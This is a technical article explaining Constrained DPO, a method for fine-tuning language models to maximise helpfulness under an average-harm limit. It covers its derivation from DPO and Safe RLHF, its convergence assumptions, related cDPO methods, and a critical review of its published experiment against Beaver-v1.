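# Constrained DPO (C-DPO): training language models to be helpful under a limit on harm

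## The problem C-DPO addresses, and the methods with similar names

Constrained DPO (C-DPO) is a method for fine-tuning large language models to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness of their responses below a chosen limit. Liu, Sun and Zheng, of Tulane University, introduced it in March 2024 in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, a short paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR. It combines two methods from 2023: Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a way of training a model on human preferences that takes relatively little computation, and Safe RLHF, which treats harm as a quantity to keep under a limit.

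C-DPO and Safe RLHF both address the problem that the more helpful response is sometimes the more harmful one. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while another follows the instruction completely and is better organised. The second should be preferred for helpfulness and the first for harmlessness. Anyone who must give a single verdict has to decide for themselves how much each quality counts, and people decide differently. When Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers for one overall preference, the workers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When asked about the two qualities separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

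### From preference pairs to DPO

The raw material of this kind of training is the preference pair: a prompt $x$ with two responses, one marked chosen ($y_w$) and the other rejected ($y_l$). To turn such comparisons into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

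$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the chance.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. Developers often build one from the language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs. This loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one.

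The next step uses the scores to change the language model. In this literature the model goes by the name of policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

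The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy gives more weight to responses that were rare under the reference. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

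A language model generates a response by sampling discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), and ordinary gradient methods cannot differentiate through that sampling. The usual solution is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that generates responses, scores them and adjusts the model in steps of limited size.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around that loop. Their derivation starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For a single prompt, the objective can be rearranged into

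$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(y \mid x)\big], \qquad \pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi_r$. It multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response by a factor that rises exponentially with the response's reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in the C-DPO experiments, a one-point lead in reward multiplies a response's odds over another by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

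The formula is of little direct use, because the normalising constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their scores, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss, with the trainable policy in place of $\pi_r$, yields the DPO loss, in which $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response:

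$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

DPO uses a classification loss on stored data. Training needs no separate reward model and generates no new text. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as effective as PPO for sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

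In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that DPO appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that finding the right data and settings took until about that autumn. This timing helps explain why so many variants followed, including C-DPO.

### Safe RLHF and the limit on average cost

DPO and ordinary RLHF both use a single ranking of the responses to each prompt, but Dai and colleagues at Peking University collected two, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Before ranking the responses, their annotators marked each question-answer pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The researchers then trained a standard reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $c(x,y)$, whose score rises with harm, on the harmlessness rankings.

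A cost model needs something that a reward model can do without. The Bradley–Terry model fixes only differences, so a cost model trained on rankings alone could shift all its scores up or down for a given prompt and fit the data equally well. A limit on such a score would mean nothing. Dai and colleagues therefore added the safe and unsafe labels to the training loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_w) - c(x,y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w\,c(x,y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big)$$

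Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response, and $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one. The last two terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these terms as Bradley–Terry comparisons with an imaginary response whose cost is exactly zero. In their first round of training, the cost model put 95.62% of test responses on the correct side of zero and ordered 74.47% of pairs correctly by harm. In the next two rounds, it put about 85% of responses on the correct side.

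With a meaningful zero in hand, Dai and colleagues first wrote down a strict requirement, the per-response constraint: maximise expected reward, subject to

$$c(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y \text{ the policy can give}$$

They judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with an average-cost constraint. In the notation that Liu and colleagues later used, the full problem becomes

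$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le C_{\mathrm{limit}}$$

Limiting the average cost is a much weaker requirement than limiting the cost of every response. For example, suppose a policy gives ten equally likely responses, nine with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +15. The average is −0.3, so the policy satisfies a limit of zero even though one response in ten is badly unsafe. A lower limit provides some margin, and Dai and colleagues lowered theirs from 0 in the first round to −3 in the second and third.

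Safe RLHF uses a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda \ge 0$, which weights the cost, to solve the constrained problem. The policy maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, while $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Both are updated during training. PPO updates the policy on freshly generated responses, and $\lambda$ is adjusted using a moving average of those responses' costs.

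Dai and colleagues tested whether adjusting the weight during training helped by also training with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights (1 and 2) did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4 evaluations. Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of responses that crowdworkers called harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. That drop cannot be attributed to the constraint alone, because the later rounds also added new preference data and prompts that the researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

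### Why neither PPO nor plain DPO would do

Liu and colleagues kept this formulation but objected to optimising it with PPO. PPO takes a lot of computation because the policy must keep generating text during training, and in Safe RLHF two further models must score all of it. Liu and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning as unstable, and a constraint makes training harder because $\lambda$ changes while the policy is still adapting to its previous value. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) make the same two complaints about methods of this type in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. Liu and colleagues did not test these complaints directly, since they did no PPO training of their own and compared their models with Beaver-v1, a Safe RLHF model that Dai's group had already published. They do report that C-DPO ran on a single graphics processor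 with 40 GB of memory, using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

DPO would remove the reinforcement learning, but it cannot solve the constrained problem without changes. Its loss requires a chosen response in each pair, and here the choice depends on $\lambda$. Suppose response B scores 3 points higher than response A on reward and 4 points higher on cost. Under the combined score, reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, B leads by $3 - 4\lambda$, so B should be chosen if $\lambda$ is below 0.75 and A if it is above. The two sets of human rankings record only that B is more helpful and more harmful, not by how much, so they do not determine which response has the higher combined score. The right value of $\lambda$ is also unknown at the start, and the DPO loss does not measure whether the policy meets the limit.

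C-DPO first trains a reward model and a cost model, as Safe RLHF does, then runs DPO repeatedly on pairs relabeled by a score that combines reward and cost. This avoids reinforcement learning but gives up DPO's other advantage, which is not needing a reward model. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), C-DPO requires training three models, the same number as Safe RLHF.

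### Other methods called cDPO

Three other methods have names that are easy to confuse with C-DPO. None of them sets a limit on harm.

*Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, November 2024), from Tencent AI Lab and Tsinghua University, presents cDPO, a method for mathematical reasoning. The method is based on the observation that a single token often leads a solution to a wrong answer. In the paper's example, a solution containing the word "owed" never reached the right answer, but replacing it with a word such as "paid" made a correct answer much more likely. To find these critical tokens, the researchers cut wrong solutions off after each token and had the model complete each shortened solution 64 times. They counted a token as critical if no completion from that point was correct and fewer than 5% were correct from any later point. They found a critical token in all 100 wrong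 solutions they examined from the MATH training set, and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

So much sampling would take too much computation for a whole training set, so Lin and colleagues estimate the critical tokens by contrast. They fine-tune one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, then compare the probabilities the two copies assign to each token of a wrong solution. The resulting score $s_t$ is low where the "incorrect" copy assigns the token a high probability and the "correct" copy does not. The DPO loss weights each token of the rejected response by $1 - s_t$, so training pushes hardest against the tokens most likely to have made the solution wrong. The chosen response keeps its ordinary DPO term. In the 2024 results, averaged over Llama-3 8B, Llama-3 70B and DeepSeek-math 7B, accuracy on GSM8K was 77.2%, against 67.0%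 for the models before this training and 75.4% for RPO, the best competing method. On the harder MATH500, the corresponding figures were 33.4%, 30.1% and 32.3%.

Conservative DPO, which also goes by cDPO, deals with mistakes in the preference labels. Eric Mitchell, one of the authors of DPO, proposed it. As Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, set it out, the method assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels may be the wrong way round and mixes the two possible losses accordingly:

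$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y_l,y_w)$$

With plain DPO, the loss on a pair keeps falling however wide the gap between the two responses becomes, whereas with this method the loss is lowest at a finite gap. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, training raises confidence in the label to 90% and then stops widening the gap. The method is still a standard point of comparison. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists it first among the remedies for noisy labels.

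C2-DPO, short for Constrained Controlled DPO, does contain a constraint, but one on probabilities. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, started from an odd habit of DPO: during training the chosen response often becomes less likely, along with the rejected one. They showed that the DPO loss also follows from a different starting problem, in which the KL penalty covers only the responses in the training data. In that problem, if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as a given response inside it, the best policy cuts the probability of the latter to at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference value. Their remedy ties the two probabilities together, so that the chosen response must rise as the rejected one falls. In practice they add a penalty to the loss:

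$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

The $\lambda$ in this formula is a fixed weight, unrelated to cost. In tests on three models of up to 13 billion parameters, C2-DPO did better than plain DPO on MT-Bench, a general test of chat quality. Asadi and colleagues published the final version of the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. C-DPO minimises the same DPO loss in every round, so its chosen responses might lose probability too. Liu and colleagues do not report the figures needed to check this.

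Capitalization doesn't distinguish these methods. *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety training, uses "CDPO" for the method of Liu and colleagues, while Asadi and colleagues use the same abbreviation for conservative DPO.

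## How C-DPO works, and what its proofs assume

C-DPO replaces the constrained problem with a series of ordinary DPO runs, each with a different weight on cost. The justification comes from Lagrangian duality, a standard technique in constrained optimisation. Liu and colleagues begin by moving the limit into the objective:

$$J(\pi_\theta,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] - C_{\mathrm{limit}}\Big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

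A policy loses $\lambda$ for every point by which its average cost exceeds the limit, and gains $\lambda$ for every point by which it stays below. For a fixed $\lambda$ no constraint is left, so there is simply a best policy, $\pi_\lambda$, and a value that it reaches. That value, as a function of $\lambda$, is the dual function:

$$g(\lambda) = \max_{\pi_\theta} J(\pi_\theta,\lambda)$$

For a policy that respects the limit, the last term of $J$ is never negative, so every $g(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the best value the constrained problem allows. Minimising $g$ gives the tightest of these bounds. If the tightest bound equals that best value, strong duality holds, and the best policy for the minimising $\lambda$ also solves the original problem.

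Finding $\pi_\lambda$ requires nothing new. The term $\lambda C_{\mathrm{limit}}$ does not depend on the policy, and what remains is the usual RLHF objective with the combined score $r - \lambda c$ in place of the reward. The solution from the DPO derivation carries over:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)\big)\Big)$$

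To minimise $g$, one needs its slope. A change in $\lambda$ also changes the best policy, but at a maximum a small change of policy has no first-order effect on $J$, so only the explicit $\lambda$ counts. The slope is $C_{\mathrm{limit}} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]$, and a gradient-descent step of size $\alpha$ gives the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\lambda}\big[c(x,y)\big] - C_{\mathrm{limit}}\Big)$$

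As in Safe RLHF, $\lambda$ rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when there is slack.

### The algorithm, round by round

Liu and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B, which they had fine-tuned on BeaverTails, a dataset in which every prompt comes with two responses, separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and a safety label for each response. They took 15,000 of its entries for preference training. For scoring they used a published reward model and a published cost model, both trained on the whole of BeaverTails. The procedure runs as follows:

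1. Score every stored response once with the reward model and the cost model. These scores never change.
2. For the current $\lambda$, compute $r - \lambda c$ for both responses in each pair, and mark the higher one as chosen and the other as rejected.
3. Run DPO on the relabelled pairs, with the fine-tuned model as the reference.
4. Draw 1,000 prompts from the training set, let the new policy write four responses to each, and average their cost scores.
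5. Update $\lambda$, store the policy with its average reward and cost, and return to step 2.
6. After the last round, return the stored policy with the highest reward among those whose average cost is below the limit.

Liu and colleagues ran 15 rounds with a limit of 0. The multiplier $\lambda$ started at 0.5 and the step size was 0.04, so an average cost of 5 would raise $\lambda$ by 0.2 in one round. The DPO runs used LoRA and a $\beta$ of 0.1, with at most 3,000 steps of 16 pairs, a little over three passes through the data. Relabelling takes very little compute because it only combines stored numbers. Most of the compute goes to the repeated DPO runs and to the 4,000 responses that the policy writes in each round, about 60,000 in all, which are used only to measure cost.

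Huang and colleagues raise two objections to this kind of update. It lacks a step that stops $\lambda$ from falling below zero, where the combined score would start to reward harm. In the published run $\lambda$ settled near 0.4, so the omission did no damage there. Their other objection is that training a language model just to obtain one slope of $g$ is wasteful, since the dual function has a closed form. In the notation used here it is

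$$g(\lambda) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z_\lambda(x)\big] + \lambda C_{\mathrm{limit}}, \qquad Z_\lambda(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Everything in it can be estimated from scored responses from the reference policy, so Huang and colleagues find $\lambda$ first and then train the language model once.

### A two-response example

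To illustrate the multiplier $\lambda$ with an invented example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. Response A is helpful but unsafe, with a reward of 5 and a cost of 4. Response B has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. Their combined scores are $5 - 4\lambda$ and $2 + \lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda = 0.6$. The relabelling step marks A as chosen when $\lambda$ is below 0.6 and B when it is above.

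Suppose the reference policy gives each response a probability of one half, $\beta = 1$, and the limit is 0. The ideal policy then gives A a probability of $\sigma(3 - 5\lambda)$.

| $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B | Chosen response | Ideal probability of A | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 | A | 0.73 | 2.66 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | tie | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.877 | 1.49 | 2.88 | B | 0.20 | 0.00 |
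| 1 | 1 | 3 | B | 0.12 | −0.40 |

The best policy under the limit still gives the unsafe response, A, with probability 0.2, which makes the average cost zero. This happens at $\lambda \approx 0.877$, where the dual function equals 2.41. The policy's average reward of 2.6 minus its KL penalty of 0.19 is also 2.41, so strong duality holds here.

### Strong duality and real networks

Strong duality requires a policy whose average cost is strictly below the limit, which is called Slater's condition. Liu and colleagues write the condition with the wrong sign. They ask for a policy that exceeds the limit by no more than some positive $\epsilon$, when it should be at least $\epsilon$ below the limit. The error is easy to fix, and the corrected condition is plausible because a model that refused every dangerous request would probably satisfy it.

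Concavity is harder to guarantee. Liu and colleagues prove it by treating the probability of each response as a separate variable. Expected reward and expected cost are then linear in these variables, and the KL penalty makes the objective curve downwards in every direction. But the proof does not cover optimization over network weights, which is what training does. Averaging the weights of two models does not in general give a model with the average of their probabilities. The objective is therefore not concave in the weights, and the tightest upper bound may be higher than any value the network can reach.

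How much this matters is the subject of work by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*. Their method, CAID, has the same two alternating steps as C-DPO, though it does keep $\lambda$ from going negative. They suppose that the network can imitate any policy to within an error $\nu$, measured both by the difference in probabilities and by the difference in KL divergence from the reference. Under this assumption and a stricter version of Slater's condition, the duality gap satisfies

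$$0 \le \text{gap} \le \big(M + \beta + M\lambda_\nu\big)\,\nu$$

where $M$ is the largest absolute score and $\lambda_\nu$ is the best multiplier for a slightly altered problem. With an additional assumption about the curvature of the dual function, the resulting policy's errors in reward and in constrained cost are at most of order $\sqrt{\nu}$. To halve that bound, $\nu$ must fall to a quarter.

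This makes the duality argument hold approximately, but nobody knows $\nu$ for an actual language model. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be small, since large networks can approximate almost any function and fine-tuning stays near the reference. The first reason is weaker for C-DPO, which trains only a small set of added weights. The error in the constraint can also be positive or negative, so a policy that is nearly optimal in this sense may still exceed the limit.

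Experiments by Zhang and colleagues give some support to C-DPO's repeated retraining and measurement, which takes a lot of computation. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, aiming to raise the average safety score by 3 to 9 points. The single-training method of Huang and colleagues tended to fall short of the low targets and overshoot the high ones. Repeated training with updated multipliers came closer to every target. A multiplier that is right for the ideal policy may not suit the policy that training actually produces, and repeated measurement can correct the difference.

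Even where strong duality holds, the rounds might not converge. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give an example with two responses where the reference policy is already optimal. Standard updates of the policy and the multiplier oscillated around the solution, while their "optimistic" method, which corrects each update with a prediction of the next one, converged. They prove that the method's final policy approaches the optimum at a geometric rate when the policy can be any distribution. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the errors in each policy update.

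Li and colleagues place C-DPO among the methods that take a few policy steps per multiplier update and have no guarantee for their final policy. That classification is debatable, because in theory C-DPO solves the policy problem fully before it updates $\lambda$, which makes it closer to CAID. This kind of descent converges if the solutions are exact and the step sizes are suitable. Which group C-DPO belongs to therefore depends on how close each DPO run comes to its optimum. Choosing the best stored policy also gives some protection against oscillation, provided that at least one round produced a good policy.

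### Hard labels and the DPO step

Each round relies on DPO to find $\pi_\lambda$. Liu and colleagues prove that DPO finds this policy if the labels come from the Bradley–Terry model applied to the combined score and there are enough of them to recover that score exactly. In the example, at $\lambda = 0.877$, A should be marked as chosen in 20% of draws, and DPO would then learn to give A a probability of 0.2.

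The implementation instead always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen, so a lead of 0.01 and a lead of 10 produce the same label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the difference and say it is meant to reduce computation.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if one response always wins, the Bradley–Terry model can match that certainty only with an infinite difference in score. The DPO loss on such a pair therefore has no minimum, and training keeps widening the margin. The probability of the losing response goes to zero whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy near the reference. They confirmed this in a toy problem with three actions and one consistent comparison for each pair of actions, where DPO ended up always taking the top-ranked action at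 every strength of regularisation they tried. Liu and colleagues adapted their equivalence proof from this paper, but the corresponding proposition there explicitly assumes that a minimum exists, and hard labels violate that assumption.

In the two-response example, perfect training on hard labels would give a policy that always answers A when $\lambda$ is below 0.6 and always answers B when it is above. Neither policy has an average cost of zero. With C-DPO's starting value and step size, the first round gives A, whose cost of 4 raises $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.66. Two rounds of B then lower it to 0.58, after which a cycle of one round of A and four of B repeats indefinitely. Over a full cycle, A appears one-fifth of the time and the cost averages zero, as in the optimal policy, but no single round produces that mixture. The algorithm would return the policy that always answers B, which has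 a reward of 2, although 2.6 was possible.

Real training is less abrupt. Among 15,000 pairs, labels flip at many different values of $\lambda$, and a label never flips if one response is both more helpful and safer. The average cost should therefore change gradually as $\lambda$ moves. Similar prompts can also have opposing labels, which push the network's shared weights in opposite directions, much as randomly drawn labels would. Training also stops after about three passes, long before any margin becomes infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as one way to limit the problem.

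But once the outcome depends on when training stops, the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ no longer describes it. More recent evidence suggests that this dependence is normal. *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026), a paper on safety training, argues that DPO-family methods rarely converge in practice. In its experiments on a Llama-3.1 model, varying $\beta$ did not predictably control how far DPO moved from the reference.

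C-DPO can move the trained policy towards the limit on harm even if DPO has not found the ideal policy, because it updates $\lambda$ using the trained policy's measured cost. This works as long as a higher $\lambda$ lowers the cost. The update does not similarly correct for lost helpfulness, so the result may not be the most helpful policy under the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* does not count C-DPO among the methods with a proven guarantee for the policy they return, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether preference-based training is optimal.

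Drawing one random label per pair would fit the theory better but add a lot of noise. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact optimum of the example moves to $\lambda \approx 0.628$, where A should win 46.5% of the draws. It would take roughly 800 draws of the same pair to distinguish that reliably from an even split. It would be better to weight the two possible losses by $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability. This is the formula of conservative DPO with a separate error rate for each pair. It needs no extra passes through the language model, since the loss already uses the probabilities of both responses. C-DPO already has trained models that supply the necessary scores, but the hard labels discard most of that information.

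### The measured cost

The update also requires the policy's true average cost, which C-DPO estimates by averaging the costs of 4,000 sampled responses, four per prompt. Individual costs vary widely. In the later test, they had a spread of 16.7 for the model that C-DPO selected. If that figure is a standard deviation, the standard error of the estimate is between about 0.26 and 0.53, depending on how similar the responses to the same prompt are. An error of half a point would move $\lambda$ by only 0.02, which is harmless.

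It matters more in the final choice. Higher reward tends to come with higher cost, so the best-scoring policy that qualifies will often be just under the limit, where half a point can decide whether it qualifies. Choosing this way also favours rounds whose cost was underestimated by chance. Taking a second sample for the selected policy, or setting the limit somewhat below the one that really matters, would reduce this risk.

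More samples cannot correct errors in the cost model. The same model labels the training pairs and measures the result, so if it assigns low costs to some kind of harmful response, training may favour such responses and the measured average cost will fall. The sampled prompts also come from the training set, so the estimate may be too low for other kinds of prompts.

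## The experiment, and what its safety guarantee covers

Liu and colleagues published one experiment. They drew 2,000 random prompts from the BeaverTails test set and had five models each write five responses to every prompt. They scored each model's 10,000 responses with the same reward and cost models that C-DPO used in training.

Four of the five models came from Llama-2-7B: the fine-tuned starting model (SFT), a plain DPO model, and two C-DPO models with λ = 1 and λ = 0.4. Plain DPO always treated the response with the higher reward as the chosen one, as C-DPO would with λ = 0. The fifth model was Beaver-v1, which Dai and colleagues produced in the first round of Safe RLHF.

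| Model | Reward (higher is more helpful) | Cost (above zero is unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.78 ± 7.07 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| DPO | 6.16 ± 6.15 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 ± 6.01 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 ± 5.79 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 ± 5.59 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

Liu and colleagues call the figures after the ± signs variances, but they are almost certainly standard deviations. If Beaver-v1's costs followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10.14, about 87% of its responses would have costs below zero, compared with practically all of them if 10.14 were the variance. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured a share of 90.58% for the same model on a similar test.

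Plain DPO raised reward by 4.38 points over the starting model but also raised the average cost, so it made the model both more helpful and more harmful. C-DPO with λ = 0.4 kept a little over half of that gain and brought the average cost just below the limit of 0. This is the cleanest comparison in the experiment because the models share a starting point, and it supports the basic claim that C-DPO can trade some helpfulness for a lower average cost.

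During training, λ fell from 0.5 and settled near 0.4, and Liu and colleagues identify the eighth and ninth rounds as the best. The test prompts were not used to adjust λ, so the result also suggests that the limit holds for other prompts from the same source. However, the starting model and both scoring models may have been trained on the test prompts, because Liu and colleagues say all three were trained on the entire BeaverTails dataset.

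The C-DPO paper does not explain where the λ = 1 model came from. The adaptive run probably did not produce it. With a step size of 0.04, λ could climb from 0.5 to 1 only if the average costs of successive rounds added up to 12.5. But when λ is above 0.4, the average cost should be negative, which pushes λ down. A separate run with a fixed λ seems more likely.

The scores of the two C-DPO models are also hard to reconcile with the theory. At λ = 0.4, the best policy maximizes average reward minus 0.4 times cost, less the KL penalty. Before the penalty, the λ = 0.4 model scores 4.49 on this measure and the λ = 1 model scores 6.69. The λ = 0.4 model can therefore be optimal only if the λ = 1 model's KL penalty is at least 2.2 points larger. With β = 0.1, that means a KL divergence at least 22 higher. This is possible for responses of several hundred tokens, but Liu and colleagues do not report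 the divergence. Otherwise, the DPO run stopped short of its optimum, and a more helpful policy within the limit may exist.

### The comparison with Beaver-v1

According to Liu and colleagues, C-DPO achieves "significantly higher rewards under the same safety constraint" than Safe RLHF. Taken literally, the claim holds, since Beaver-v1 also had a limit of 0 and both models stay below it in the test.

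But Beaver-v1 is more than 11 points below the limit and the λ = 0.4 model is barely below it, so some of the 3.87-point difference in reward exists because Beaver-v1 is safer than the limit requires. The λ = 1 model is a better match, with a cost 2.17 points higher than Beaver-v1's and a reward 2.51 points higher. Liu and colleagues call the difference in cost marginal, but both differences are far too large to be sampling error.

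The two methods also started from different models. Beaver-v1 began as Alpaca-7B, a first-generation LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 general instructions. C-DPO began with the newer Llama-2, fine-tuned on the dataset the test prompts came from. Dai and colleagues had suggested that moving to Llama-2 could improve their results.

We can allow for this by comparing each model with its own starting point. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, Safe RLHF lowered Alpaca-7B's average cost by 18.74 points and its reward by 0.71. C-DPO with λ = 1 lowered the cost of its starting model by 20.10 points and raised the reward by 1.12. The prompts differed, and Llama-2 may respond better to fine-tuning, but the comparison suggests that a better starting point does not explain all of C-DPO's lead. A conclusive test would require running Safe RLHF from the same model on the same data.

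Liu and colleagues also used the same reward and cost models for training and evaluation, to keep the comparison consistent. Safe RLHF used these models too, so the choice may not favour either method. It can still overstate how well both perform, because the evaluation cannot detect the scoring models' own errors. Dai and colleagues trained separate scoring models for evaluation and also had GPT-4 and human judges compare the responses, whereas Liu and colleagues report no human evaluation.

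A model's measured safety can depend heavily on the judge and the prompts. Peng and colleagues found that the cost model rated 90.58% of Beaver-v1's responses as safe, while GPT-4o rated 51.16% as safe. The gap reflects harder prompts as well as a different judge, because most of the prompts that GPT-4o judged came from other collections, written to test for malicious instructions, hate speech and physical danger.

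The experiment was also narrow. Liu and colleagues took measurements only on BeaverTails, although they write that C-DPO outperformed reinforcement-learning methods "across various datasets". They used one random seed, so we don't know how much the result would vary between training runs. They did not test any jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, even though their introduction mentions adversarial inputs.

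### What the limit covers

Liu and colleagues write that C-DPO "provides a safety guarantee" that DPO lacks, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes it as "offering explicit safety guarantees". The guarantee covers only the average cost that the cost model assigns to responses to prompts like those in the training set. The proofs establish it for an idealised version of the algorithm. For a real network, the evidence is the measured average cost of −0.58.

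The standard error of that average is $16.70/\sqrt{10{,}000} \approx 0.17$ if all 10,000 responses are independent, and up to $16.70/\sqrt{2{,}000} \approx 0.37$ if responses to the same prompt are alike. The average is therefore between 1.6 and 3.5 standard errors below zero. With the larger standard error, a model whose true average was exactly zero would produce a result this low about 6% of the time. The model probably meets the limit, but only by a small margin.

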